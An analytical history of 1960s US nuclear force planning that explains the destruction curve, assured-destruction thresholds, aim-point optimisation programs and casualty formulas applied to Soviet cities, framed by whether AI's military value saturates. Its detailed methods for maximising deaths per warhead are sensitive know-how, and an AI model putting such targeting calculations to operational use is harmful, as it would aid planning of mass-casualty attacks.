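# Finite Target Sets, the Flat of the Destruction Curve, and Whether AI's Military Value Levels Off

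## What systems analysts meant by "enough"

In September 1961 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had to advise President Kennedy on how many long-range nuclear missiles and bombers the country should own by 1967. The Air Force and the Navy wanted far more than he did. The widest gap was over Minuteman, a long-range missile housed in concrete silos. The Air Force proposed 2,300 of the silo-based version and McNamara proposed 900. All told, the services' plans would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than his own, which came to $31 billion. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, advised against the extra spending because it ran into "strongly diminishing returns" and would destroy few extra targets. (His own estimates bore him out on cities, where the two forces did equal damage, better than on Soviet missile sites.)

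Over the next few years his civilian staff turned that judgment into a graph. It plotted the share of Soviet population or industry that would be destroyed against the number of nuclear warheads reaching the Soviet Union. The line, called the destruction curve, climbs steeply and then levels off. McNamara's staff used it to argue that a force was enough if, even after a Soviet first strike, it could kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and wreck half the industry. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question of whether a country can reach a point where more of it brings no further military gain. The answer depends on exactly what leveled off in the 1960s, which the term "diminishing returns" describes only loosely.

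### The analysts and their method

Alain Enthoven, who led the staff, was an economist from the RAND Corporation, which did research under contract to the Air Force. He moved to the Pentagon in 1960 because RAND's studies seemed to end up in the files without anyone acting on them, as he recalled in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). McNamara appointed Charles Hitch, Enthoven's old superior at RAND, as his comptroller, and Hitch put Enthoven in charge of systems analysis. In 1965 the job became an assistant secretaryship with its own office. In 1971 Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who also worked there, published *How Much Is Enough?*, which contains the office's best-known figures.

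Enthoven told the broadcaster WGBH that before McNamara, military staffs worked out what forces the country needed without considering cost, while the comptroller considered cost and stayed out of military needs. Enthoven and Rowen (1961) attacked the thinking behind this arrangement in the RAND paper *Defense Planning and Organization*. They called it the "requirements approach," the belief that security demands a fixed number of aircraft and men, which the country must supply whatever the price. They objected that nobody can buy complete security, so "it is always a question of more or less." They added that the approach protected weak spending, because the security of the United States seems to be at stake when Congress must accept or reject a whole bomber program. Congress can argue more sensibly about whether to buy the last fifty bombers.

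The analysts instead wanted marginal analysis, which means working out what the next unit adds and what else the same money would buy. Enthoven once remarked that people learn this theory as sophomores but come to believe it only after the PhD, according to a passage from Clark Murdock's *Defense Policy Formulation* reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019).

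In the 1961 memorandum, McNamara recommended buying 640 KC-135 tankers, the aircraft that refuel bombers in flight, instead of the 800 the Air Force wanted. The B-52 bombers needed about 470 tankers to reach their targets, and another 170 covered other duties. The remaining 160 would have helped bombers get past Soviet defenses more often by letting them choose better routes or fly low for longer. But McNamara already planned to buy Skybolt, a missile that bombers would launch against those defenses, and he thought it would do the job better. On that reasoning, the extra tankers would have added little for their $1.1 billion cost, even though the bombers could not have done their job without the first 470.

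Marginal analysis has a weakness in military affairs because the value of the next weapon depends on how the opponent responds to it. Enthoven and Rowen criticized the requirements approach early on for treating the enemy as fixed. The same problem arose when McNamara asked Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to settle their differences over a missile defense for American cities. They seemed to have dozens of disagreements, but Enthoven told the LBJ Presidential Library that most of them made little difference to the result. The Soviet Union's reaction to the defense did matter, and hardly anyone had been thinking about it.

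### What the analysts counted

Assured destruction, the standard that came to determine the size of the force, means the ability to inflict a stated level of damage on an attacker's society after absorbing its first strike. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview he gave long after leaving office, McNamara said his staff estimated how many American weapons a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy, added the number needed afterwards to do unacceptable damage, and took the total as the force to buy.

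Damage limiting instead aims to reduce the harm to one's own country through defenses, shelters and strikes on enemy weapons. Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, spent most of a year studying it for the Pentagon, comparing offensive weapons, air and missile defenses, warning systems and fallout shelters. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, he writes that his main finding was the dominance of offensive systems in the strategic balance. Strikes on an opponent's weapons and forces, rather than on its cities and industry, are called counterforce. A force that is more than large enough for assured destruction can still be far too small for counterforce.

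The horizontal axis of the destruction curve counts delivered warheads, meaning those that survive the enemy's attack, work, get through the defenses and explode on their targets. Most inventories would deliver far fewer warheads than they contain. McNamara's recommended force would have had 4,180 weapons on alert in 1967. He expected 1,508 of them to arrive on middling assumptions and 638 on pessimistic ones. So a claim that "400 warheads are enough" may imply an inventory several times that size.

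Warheads also differ in yield, the energy they release, which engineers express as a weight of TNT: a kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton a million. Damage does not grow in step with yield. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, so the distance at which the blast still has a given strength grows only as the cube root of the yield. The area inside that distance grows as the square of the distance, and therefore as the yield to the power 2/3. Analysts accordingly convert each weapon to equivalent megatons:

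equivalent megatons = (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

A 1-megaton warhead counts as 1 equivalent megaton. A 100-kiloton warhead has a yield of 0.1 megatons, so it counts as 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.215. The larger weapon therefore destroys about 4.6 times the area of the smaller one, although it releases ten times the energy. Ten 100-kiloton warheads have the same total yield as one 1-megaton warhead but count as 2.15 equivalent megatons, so they cover more than twice the area. The measure suits cities, which are large and soft. Accuracy matters much more against a small hardened target such as a silo, which is one reason McNamara thought raw megatonnage was a poor way to compare forces.

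### Four claims about a curve

A curve shows diminishing returns when each added unit achieves less than the one before, but the total may still grow without limit. All three formulas in the table have diminishing returns.

| n | √n | log₂ n | 1 − exp(−n/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 63.2% |
| 200 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 86.5% |
| 400 | 20.0 | 8.6 | 98.2% |
| 800 | 28.3 | 9.6 | 99.97% |

With the square root, each doubling of n adds more than the last, even though each single unit adds less. With logarithmic returns, each doubling adds the same amount, here exactly 1, so each equal gain takes more units than the one before, but the total never stops growing.

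The last column has a ceiling, a total it cannot exceed however much one adds. Its formula assumes that each warhead destroys one part in k of whatever is still standing. After one warhead a share 1 − 1/k survives, and after n warheads (1 − 1/k)^n, which for large k is very nearly exp(−n/k). The destroyed share is therefore about 1 − exp(−n/k). With k = 100, the first warhead destroys about one percentage point of the target, the hundredth about 0.37 and the four-hundredth about 0.02. By then the attacker is on the flat of the curve, the region where added units achieve almost nothing.

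The logarithm and the saturating formula are easy to confuse over a short range. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Enthoven and Smith's book gives two of their results: 100 delivered warheads of one equivalent megaton each would destroy 59 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, and 200 would destroy 72 percent. A logarithmic curve that gains 13 points per doubling fits both results, but it passes 100 percent at about 900 warheads. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so only a curve that measures something open-ended can rise without limit.

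The position of a curve's knee, the point where it is said to bend from steep to flat, can depend on how the graph is drawn. A logarithm plotted on ordinary axes appears to bend, but the bend moves when the range changes. On a square graph running from 1 to 100, the curve has a slope of 45 degrees a little above 21. If the graph runs to 10,000, that point is near 1,090. This happens because ln(100n) equals ln(n) plus a constant, so stretching the horizontal axis a hundredfold shifts the curve up or down without changing its shape. If each doubling takes up an equal width on the horizontal axis, the logarithm becomes a straight line.

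The saturating curve at least has a scale of its own, k, which does not depend on how the graph is drawn, but it has no corner. With k = 100, each additional warhead lowers the slope by about 1 percent along the whole curve, so the formula does not determine whether the knee is at 150 or 300, and the analyst has to choose.

With 200 targets and warheads that never miss, the destruction curve has a real corner: the 200th warhead adds half a percentage point of destruction and the 201st adds nothing. Misses and duplicate hits would round off the corner, but the curve would still flatten because the target set is finite. A finite target set is a list of targets that the opponent cannot readily lengthen, each of which needs destroying only once.

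Enthoven relied on this idea when he explained the flat of the curve in the mid-1980s. If you plot dollars spent against targets destroyed, he said in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, the line goes flat "because you've shot at everything that's worth shooting at." His claim depends on the list of targets. McNamara's 1961 planning figures had 200 aim points (places to aim a warhead) in Soviet cities and industry for both 1965 and 1967. For hardened missile sites, they had 200 to 500 aim points for 1965 and 400 to 1,100 for 1967, with one missile at each. The Soviet Union could build new silos more quickly than new cities, and every new silo gave American counterforce planners a reason to ask for more warheads.

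### Where to stop

Even when the destruction curve has a ceiling, a buyer has to put a value on the damage and a price on the warhead to decide how many to buy. The buyer stops when the next warhead costs more than the damage it adds is worth. Let V be the value of complete destruction, measured in warhead prices. On the saturating curve, the buyer stops at n = k × ln(V/k), which is 230 warheads when k = 100 and V = 1,000. A buyer who values the same damage ten times as highly stops at 461.

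If the curve is instead logarithmic, and scaled so that the first buyer again stops at 230 weapons, the second buyer, who values damage ten times as highly, stops at 2,300. On a logarithmic curve, the number of weapons a buyer wants is proportional to the value they place on damage, whereas near a ceiling, buyers who disagree widely about that value still want forces of roughly similar size.

V had no market price. The buyer wanted the threat to affect Soviet leaders, and the worth of that effect was a matter of judgment. Enthoven thought that on such problems "there is no such thing as a best answer," and that analysis was useful for showing decision-makers which assumptions mattered and helping them avoid the worst mistakes.

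Judgments of how many missiles were enough varied a good deal. McNamara recalled to WGBH that a commander of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had recommended 10,000 Minutemen. The Air Force chief of staff cut this to 3,000, McNamara asked for 1,000, and he thought Carl Kaysen of the White House staff would have settled for perhaps 400. McNamara attributed his difference with Kaysen to their assumptions about the size of the future Soviet force. He suspected that Kaysen had planned for the most likely one, while he himself had planned for the worst that still seemed probable.

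Preble and Ruiz, in *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent*, object to asking "how much is enough?" until someone has said "enough for what?", since one arsenal can be excessive for one purpose and inadequate for another. The same applies to AI. The horizontal axis could measure computing power or a model's skill, and the vertical axis could measure targets struck, flaws found in an enemy's software, or a lead over a rival. For each pairing, an analyst can ask the 1960s question of whether there is an amount beyond which more adds almost nothing.

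## How the city-destruction curve was calculated

Each point on the destruction curve gives the damage from a certain number of delivered warheads, aimed as well as the attacker can. To draw the curve, analysts needed a map of where people and factories were, a rule for what one warhead does to the people around it, and a way of picking the next aim point. They repeated the last step hundreds of times and added up the deaths.

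### Turning cities into circles

The calculation starts from a list of cities ranked by population or industrial output. The ranking alone does not determine the order of attack, because the third warhead on a large city may kill fewer people than the first on a small one. In *Damage Limiting*, a January 1964 study for the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the attacker therefore strikes targets in order of the worth destroyed per missile.

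The analysts also needed to know how people were spread within each city. In the 1960s they used census tracts, treating each of these small districts as a point with a known number of residents. Later planners replaced the tracts with P-95 circles, each drawn so that 95 percent of the people in a built-up area live inside it. In *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, an environmental group's reconstruction of American targeting, McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001) found the circles still in use in a 1999 briefing by the US Strategic Command. Planners drew them for urban areas of 25,000 people or more. Each circle had a radius of half a nautical mile to seven nautical miles (a nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles) and held at least 2,500 people.

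A large city needs many circles. In 1979 Science Applications, a Pentagon contractor, covered 144 million Soviet citizens with 1,532 circular population centers, using between one and 92 per city. It assumed that the population of each circle thinned out from the middle in a bell-shaped curve. This reduced each city to a short list of positions, radii and head counts that a computer of the time could handle.

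### What one warhead does

The main cause of death in these calculations is blast, the wave of compressed air that spreads from the explosion. Analysts measure it as overpressure, the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). The January 1964 study set the lethal level at 6.5 psi for people without special blast shelters.

Schmidt (1971), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Urban Blast Fatality Calculations*, used the same figure. Schmidt worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that served the Pentagon, and described the method in unusual detail. He defined the lethal radius as the distance at which the overpressure kills half the people exposed to it, which was 3.7 miles for a 5-megaton warhead exploding on the ground. Blast distances grow as the cube root of yield, so the radius for one megaton is about 2.2 miles, which encloses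 roughly 15 square miles.

The radius is not a sharp edge. In Schmidt's model, the chance of death is close to certainty at the point of the explosion, one half at the lethal radius, and near zero well beyond it. He then allowed for aiming errors and for warheads that fail. In his standard case, half the warheads land within half a nautical mile of the aim point and a quarter never work at all. (The destruction curve leaves these failures out, since it counts only delivered warheads.)

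Most studies of the period left out fire, and their treatment of fallout and evacuation varied. These choices shift the curve considerably but do not change the procedure for calculating it.

### Choosing the next aim point

In 1964 Hugh Everett, a physicist better known for the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, wrote a FORTRAN program of about 190 lines at the Institute for Defense Analyses to choose aim points. Schmidt used a modified version and describes how it worked.

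The program lays a six-by-six grid of points over the city and tries a warhead at each one. For each trial, it multiplies the population of every census tract by the chance of death at its distance from the warhead, then adds up the results. It repeats the search on a finer grid around the best point, halving the spacing each time until further refinement would make little difference. It then subtracts the expected deaths from each tract before placing the next warhead.

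This method places warheads one at a time, and the best place for the first is not always part of the best plan for several. One warhead on a round city belongs in the center, but two may do more damage on either side of it. Everett's program partly corrected for this. If a later warhead would kill more people than an earlier one, the program had evidently missed a good target, so it removed all the warheads back to the earlier one and started again from there. Schmidt reports a test on Washington that compared the program's attacks with about 7,000 random ones. The best random attack was a few percent better with two or three warheads, but after five the program always did better. He judged that its answers were usually within 1 percent of the optimum.

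In *An Optimization Study of Blast Shelter Deployment* (1966), Mitchell, Benson and Galiano of the Lambda Corporation, a Pentagon subcontractor, instead used a model by Benson that laid out the whole attack on a city at once and then adjusted the individual aim points.

The subtraction step uses averages, so no real attack would leave a city as the program describes it. If a warhead has a 75 percent chance of working, the program removes up to 75 percent of the people near it, but a real warhead would kill nearly everyone there or nobody. To see how much this mattered, Schmidt ran 400 simulated attacks on Detroit in which each warhead either worked or failed at random. The average number of survivors was within 2 percentage points of the program's figure, but after five warheads the individual results had a standard deviation of 11 points, almost all of it due to failures. That is a large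 uncertainty for one city, but the random differences mostly cancel over several hundred cities, so a national total is much less uncertain than the figure for any one city.

To combine the cities, the planner needs to know how many warheads each should get. Everett had a general method for such problems, which Mitchell and colleagues used for shelters. The planner sets a minimum number of deaths per warhead and adds warheads to each city until the next one would kill fewer people than that. In Schmidt's run on Flint, Michigan, successive 5-megaton warheads would kill about 177,000, 64,000, 32,000, 23,000, 15,000 and 9,000 people. If the minimum is 50,000, Flint gets two warheads. At 20,000 it gets four, and at 10,000 it gets five. Adding up the warheads and the deaths across all cities gives one point on the national curve, and lowering the minimum gives the next point to the right.

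This minimum is also the slope of the curve, so a planner who sets it has chosen where on the curve to stop.

### The Q and A formula

Running such a program for every city was slow. Schmidt's typical calculation, 50 warheads on one city, took about an hour of computer time. Around a decade after McNamara, according to McKinzie and colleagues, military planners adopted a shortcut called the Q and A method. They ran the full calculation once for each of ten classes of city, with a given type of warhead, and fitted a simple formula to the results:

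D(n) = 1 − Q^(n^A)

D(n) is the share of the city's population that n warheads kill. Q is the share that survives the first warhead, so if the first warhead kills 60 percent of the city, Q = 0.4. A adjusts the exponent for everything that makes later warheads less effective than the first.

Without A, this is the simple exponential formula, in which each warhead kills the same fraction of the people still alive. That would be accurate if the survivors spread out evenly over the city before each new strike. In reality, most survivors are in the thinly settled outskirts, and each new blast partly overlaps ground already destroyed. An A below 1 accounts for both effects by making the exponent grow more slowly than the number of warheads.

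Schmidt's Flint run is a good test of this formula, although he did not use it. The first warhead kills almost exactly half the population, which gives Q = 0.5, and A = 0.7 fits the rest. For two warheads, the exponent is 2^0.7, or 1.62, and 0.5^1.62 is 0.324, so about 32 percent survive and 68 percent die.

| Warheads | n^0.7 | Killed, by the formula | Killed, in the Flint run | Killed if A were 1 |
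|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1.62 | 67.6% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 2.16 | 77.6% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 2.64 | 83.9% | 84.0% | 93.8% |

With two numbers, the formula matches the full calculation to within a percentage point. The last column shows the effect of leaving out A. Without A, a planner would expect four warheads to leave 6 percent of Flint alive, but the full calculation gives 16 percent.

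The slower decline has a theoretical explanation. Robert Galiano and Everett worked out what happens when an attacker spreads many small warheads in the best way over a city whose population density follows a bell curve. The share of the population that survives is (1 + √x) × exp(−√x), where x is the total lethal area of the warheads divided by the area of the city's core. Under this "square root damage law," killing 90 percent of a city takes 5.4 times as many warheads as killing half, compared with 3.3 times under the simple exponential formula. Schmidt found that the square root law matched his computer runs well, often to within 1 percent.

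The formula can fit the program's output well even if the program is wrong about cities. The original Q and A values were based on the assumptions that everyone was indoors at night in multistory concrete buildings, without warning, and that only blast and the first burst of radiation killed them. The formula depends on these assumptions, although they do not appear in it. Schmidt himself thought it difficult, if not impossible, to find a nationwide estimate that was unlikely to contain large errors, and he blamed careless treatment of individual cities.

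### The 1964 runs on the Soviet Union

*A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (Director of Defense Research and Engineering, September 1964), the successor to the January study, applies the whole procedure to a country. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, an analysis office that served the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calculated the damage from up to 900 one-megaton warheads on the 306 Soviet cities with more than 50,000 people, using tract data from the 1959 census. Because each warhead yields one megaton, the number of warheads equals the total in both megatons and equivalent megatons.

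The 306 cities held 58 million people, or 28 percent of the Soviet population, so even an attack that killed everyone in them would have left 72 percent of the country alive, apart from deaths elsewhere from fallout. To get a fuller curve for 1970, the study group enlarged the cities to allow for migration from the countryside, which it expected to raise the urban share of the population from under half to about 56 percent. It also extended the attack to towns below 50,000 people, giving each an average of one and a quarter warheads, which it expected to kill 90 percent of the inhabitants.

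The results assume that the Soviet Union has built fallout shelters for its whole population, and they include deaths from a separate 2,500-megaton attack on military targets.

| Megatons on cities | Total population killed | Urban population killed | Megatons added for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 15% | 50 |
| 325 | 20% | 33% | 275 |
| 790 | 30% | 50% | 465 |
| 1,625 | 40% | 68% | 835 |
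| about 5,500 | 50% | 85% | about 3,875 |

Each 10 percent of the population is about 24 million people, so each added warhead kills roughly 89,000 people between 50 and 325 megatons, but only about 6,300 between 1,625 and 5,500 megatons. The group noted that killing more than 30 percent of the population required targeting small cities. A one-megaton warhead is lethal over 15 square miles, and when it hits a town of 10,000, most of that area is fields.

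An attack on the United States would have hit a more concentrated population. The group calculated that by 1970 more than half of all Americans would live in 53 metropolitan areas, while even 500 Soviet cities would hold less than 40 percent of the Soviet population. The first figure looks a little off. The study's table has 47 areas holding 45 percent of Americans and 100 areas holding 57 percent, which puts the halfway mark somewhere above 60. The two units are also not quite comparable, since an American metropolitan area includes suburbs and sometimes two or three neighboring cities, but the gap is far too large for definitions to explain. About 44 percent of Soviet citizens would still live in the countryside or in settlements of fewer than about 2,000 people.

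Individually, Soviet cities were easier targets than American ones. Only Moscow and Leningrad had built-up areas of more than 100 square miles, compared with 62 urban areas in the United States. Soviet cities were also two to three times as dense as the main American cities, so a warhead of a given size would hit more people. These advantages for an attacker did not extend to the tens of millions of people who lived outside the large Soviet cities.

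### Why industry fell first

Factories were much more concentrated than people. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's group found that Soviet industry was distributed among cities in almost the same way as American industry, with a large share in the biggest ones. But Soviet cities covered less ground, so their factories stood closer together, and an attacker needed fewer warheads to destroy a given percentage of Soviet industry than of American industry.

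The group plotted surviving industry against surviving population for attacks aimed at killing as many people as possible. As surviving population falls from 95 to 90 percent, surviving industry drops from 80 to 50 percent. As surviving population falls from 80 to 75 percent, surviving industry drops by only about 5 points. This is because the early warheads hit the big cities, which contain the factories, while later ones hit smaller places that together have many people but little industry.

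Together with the megatonnage table, this implies that around 50 one-megaton warheads on cities would destroy half of Soviet industry and leave nine-tenths of the population alive. If the attack had been aimed at industry, the industrial curve would have risen at least as steeply.

American data show the same tendency, but more weakly. Mitchell and colleagues divided the United States into small cells and sorted them by population density. Areas with fewer than 5,000 people per square nautical mile contained 47 percent of the population but 31 percent of industry. The difference was bound to be greater in the Soviet Union because it had so many farmers.

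There are two destruction curves with different shapes, which matters for the argument that a modest force was enough. The industrial curve rises very fast and then nearly levels off, while the population curve rises more slowly and keeps rising.

### Where the shape comes from

A hypothetical country helps explain the shape of the population curve. Its largest city has 6 million people, the second has 3 million, the third has 2 million, and the city of rank r has 6 million/r. Many real countries roughly follow this pattern. In this example, each warhead kills half of the people still alive in the city it hits.

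The first warhead kills 3 million people in the largest city. The next two kill 1.5 million each, one in a second strike on the largest city and the other in the second-largest. The fourth kills 1 million in the third-largest city. The fifth, sixth and seventh kill 750,000 each, in a third strike on the largest city, a second strike on the second-largest and a first strike on the fourth-largest.

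The general rule comes from counting the warheads that kill at least some number L of people. The first warhead on the city of rank r kills 3 million/r people, so it kills at least L in every city down to rank 3 million/L. A city's second warhead kills half as many, so it kills at least L down to rank 1.5 million/L. The third does so down to rank 0.75 million/L, and so on. Adding these counts shows that about 6 million/L warheads kill at least L people each, so the nth warhead kills about 6 million/n people. This gives an estimate of 60,000 for the hundredth warhead, compared with 57,700 from an exact count.

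The deaths added by going from n warheads to 2n are the sum of 6 million/k for every k in between. That sum is close to 6 million × ln 2, or 4.2 million, whatever n is. Counting exactly, and letting the list of cities run on without end:

| Warheads | Total killed | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 20.4 million | – |
| 127 | 24.5 million | 4.0 million |
| 255 | 28.5 million | 4.1 million |
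| 511 | 32.6 million | 4.1 million |

These are logarithmic returns, with about 4 million more deaths for each doubling.

The assumption that each warhead kills half the survivors hardly affects the result. If the warheads follow the Q and A formula instead, the shares that successive warheads kill in a city still add up to the whole city. About 6 million/L warheads therefore still kill at least L people each, and the nth warhead still kills about 6 million/n. The logarithm comes from the sizes of the cities. Better or worse warheads change how often the attacker returns to Moscow before moving on to a provincial town, but over a long attack the total changes little.

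The same weapons used against the same people give a curve that flattens when the number of cities is limited. Suppose the toy country has only 306 cities, as in the 1964 runs, with a total of 37.8 million people. By the 608th warhead, the attacker has hit every city at least once and killed 33.7 million people. After that, every 306 additional warheads halve the number of survivors. Doubling the attack to about 1,216 warheads adds 3.1 million deaths, doubling it again adds about 1 million, and the next doubling adds almost none.

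McNamara gave much the same explanation for his own figures. He said that beyond about 850 delivered warheads, the attack would hit cities of fewer than 20,000 people, each needing its own warhead. In the toy country, a city of 20,000 ranks 300th and is first hit by about the 600th warhead, which is reasonably close to McNamara's 850 for a one-line formula.

The toy country is too small, though. Its first 500 cities hold 41 million people, whereas the top 500 Soviet cities could have held more than twice that by 1970. Below the first few Soviet cities, population must have fallen with rank more slowly than 6 million/r, so each doubling of the attack should add more deaths than the previous one until cities begin to run out.

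The 1964 table fits this. From 50 to 325 megatons, each doubling of the megatonnage kills another 3.7 percent of the population. The gain per doubling is 7.8 percent from 325 to 790 megatons and 9.6 percent from 790 to 1,625. The 3.7 percent figure is rough because the deaths at 50 megatons include some from the attack on military targets, but the gain still rises between the next two ranges. Past 1,625 megatons, where the attack uses more than one warhead apiece on small towns, the gain drops to 5.7 percent.

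## How the 20–25 percent and 50 percent levels were chosen

On December 3, 1964, McNamara sent President Johnson a national version of these calculations. His memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, has a table of the damage that 100 to 1,600 delivered one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union. He assumed that the country would have 240 million people in 1970, 140 million of them in cities, and that few would have protection from fallout. Enthoven and Smith later published somewhat different figures. The right-hand columns give their figures for the two smallest attacks, as the State Department reports them.

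| Delivered warheads | Killed (1964) | Industry destroyed (1964) | Killed (Enthoven and Smith) | Industry destroyed (Enthoven and Smith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million (11%) | 50% | 37 million (15%) | 59% |
| 200 | 46 million (19%) | 65% | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 68 million (28%) | 74% | – | – |
| 800 | 94 million (39%) | 77% | – | – |
| 1,200 | 109 million (45%) | 79% | – | – |
| 1,600 | 118 million (49%) | 80% | – | – |

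McNamara drew the President's attention to the row for 400 warheads, which would kill nearly 30 percent of the population and destroy almost three-quarters of industry. Doubling the number of warheads would add "only about ten percentage points" to the deaths and three points to the industrial damage, because the attacker would have to target smaller and smaller towns. Later in the memorandum he wrote that returns start to diminish rapidly beyond about 400. When McKinzie and colleagues reprinted the table in 2001, they called this a "knee" at 400 equivalent megatons.

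### Deaths do not level off at 400

The curve formed by the industrial column bends. Calculating how much each doubling of the attack adds to the population column shows whether its curve bends too. McNamara's memorandum does not include this calculation, but it contains all the figures required.

| Doubling | Deaths added | Urban deaths added | Industry added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 21 million | 20 million | 15 points |
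| 200 to 400 | 22 million | 17 million | 9 points |
| 400 to 800 | 26 million | 20 million | 3 points |
| 800 to 1,600 | 24 million | 20 million | 3 points |

Each doubling kills another 21 to 26 million people, so the curve is close to logarithmic. The doubling from 400 to 800, which McNamara singled out as disappointing, adds more deaths than any other. If the curve had a knee at 400, that doubling should have added far fewer deaths than the one before it.

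This is hard to see in the table because its rows double up to 800 warheads and then go up by 400 at a time, so the added deaths seem to fall from 26 million to 15 million and then to 9 million. McNamara did count by doublings for a Soviet attack on the United States with 10-megaton warheads. He noted that each doubling would destroy about another 10 percent of American industry, and he did not suggest a stopping point there.

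He also gave Johnson figures for a Soviet Union with fallout shelters for everyone. In that case, deaths rise from 17 million at 100 warheads to 95 million at 1,600, with successive doublings adding 15, 19, 23 and 21 million. These figures probably came from the same work as the Pentagon's September 1964 study, since the two population curves nearly coincide.

His explanation about small towns is broadly right but doesn't quite fit his numbers. If warheads beyond about the 850th fell on towns of fewer than 20,000 people, going from 800 to 1,200 warheads could hardly add 13 million urban deaths, or 32,500 per added warhead. Fallout drifting from one town to another may explain part of the gap.

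McNamara was right that each additional warhead kills fewer people than the last. The first 100 kill 250,000 people apiece, and those between 400 and 800 kill 65,000 apiece. But deaths per additional warhead fall throughout the table, so the decline alone is no reason to choose 400 over another number.

In his discussion of damage limiting, he gave a better reason for stopping near there. Suppose American missiles had already struck the Soviet cities. Bombers sent against military targets would then kill about as many people through fallout as they would by attacking the remaining cities, and they might also destroy weapons that would otherwise hit the United States. The later warheads were therefore better used against military targets. This argument works whether the curve is smooth or bent, but it depends on what else the warheads could do and does little to establish how many deaths are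 enough to deter.

### When the percentages appeared

McNamara's first recommendations did not include these percentages. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, a 1961 summary, describes forces that McNamara designed to fall between two extremes. One was "minimum deterrence," which he rejected because deterrence might fail and the United States would then need to strike military targets. The other was a "full first strike capability," the ability to disarm the Soviet Union by attacking first.

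Assured destruction became McNamara's main argument two years later. Carl Kaysen reviewed his August 1963 draft and sent comments to McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, on October 25, according to *October 1963*, a list of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian. In the comments, which the office also published, Kaysen noted that McNamara had justified his missiles in 1961 by their ability to strike Soviet forces and in 1962 by their ability to limit damage. In 1963 he justified them by assured destruction, which the draft defined as the ability to destroy a "sufficient fraction" of Soviet people and industry, without specifying the fraction.

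In the December 1964 memorandum, McNamara wrote that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter, but that it seemed reasonable to assume that losing 25 percent of its population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity would destroy the Soviet Union "as a national society." The phrase echoed a Joint Chiefs of Staff definition he had just quoted. He called such losses "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation."

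McKinzie and colleagues date this passage to a memorandum to Kennedy of November 21, 1962. That date is almost certainly wrong, because the passage appears word for word in McNamara's 1964 memorandum, along with the table and the comments on it that McKinzie and colleagues also quote. The National Security Archive, which published the 1964 memorandum, heads it "Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation" and dates it December 3. The argument in 1962 was also different. On November 20 of that year the Joint Chiefs sent McNamara their comments on his draft, and the extract that the State Department prints concerns whether a full first-strike capability was feasible.

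Fifty-five million is a quarter of 220 million, roughly the Soviet population in 1962, but the table in the same memorandum assumes a population of 240 million. McNamara's staff may have copied the figure from an earlier paper, or may just not have updated it. Either way, the passage and its table both date from December 1964.

In *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Michael Krepon gives the early standard as destroying 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry. He says McNamara later lowered it to 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry, the levels that Enthoven and Smith made famous.

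The official papers from the years between are less clear. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (November 1965), McNamara told Johnson that "we cannot and need not state with precision" how much destruction was necessary. He measured the requirement in weapons instead, and calculated the cost of assured destruction as that of being able to deliver 400 one-megaton warheads. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, he again wrote of destroying Soviet society, but the government has kept the accompanying percentages secret.

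By the late 1970s the Pentagon was stating its requirement as a number of cities. McKinzie and colleagues quote the Secretary of Defense's report for fiscal 1979, which called for the ability to destroy at least 200 major Soviet cities. In McNamara's 1964 list, the 200 largest cities held 30 percent of the population and 73 percent of industry, so the new requirement was somewhat stricter than McNamara's original one.

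### The new measure of industry

The drop from two-thirds of industry to one-half may have come from a change in how McNamara's staff measured Soviet industrial capacity, which he reported in the November 1965 memorandum. The year before, they had combined gross industrial product with an index of "War Support Industries." The war industries were concentrated in a few places, so a small attack appeared to destroy a large share of the total. The new measure used gross industrial product alone, which lowered the estimated damage for every size of attack.

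Declassifiers deleted the numbers from the 1965 table, but McNamara's public statements give some idea of the drop. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966) quotes him telling Congress that the ability to detonate 400 one-megaton warheads over Soviet cities would be "a completely adequate deterrent." In his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara said that 400 delivered weapons would destroy over one-third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In 1964 he had estimated that 400 warheads would destroy 74 percent of industry.

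So the 400 warheads that met a standard of two-thirds in 1964 would have failed it under the new measure, although neither the weapons nor the factories had changed. Lowering the standard to one-half would have let them pass. The timing also fits this explanation, because the phrase "half of the industrial capacity" appears in the memorandum that announced the new measure.

But the new measure can't explain why the population figure also fell. In 1965 McNamara's staff raised their estimates of deaths from smaller attacks, which was, if anything, a reason to raise that figure. The 50 percent figure for industry wasn't new either, since the August 1963 draft had already assigned enough weapons to 215 urban and industrial targets to destroy that share of Soviet industry, whichever size of missile force McNamara chose.

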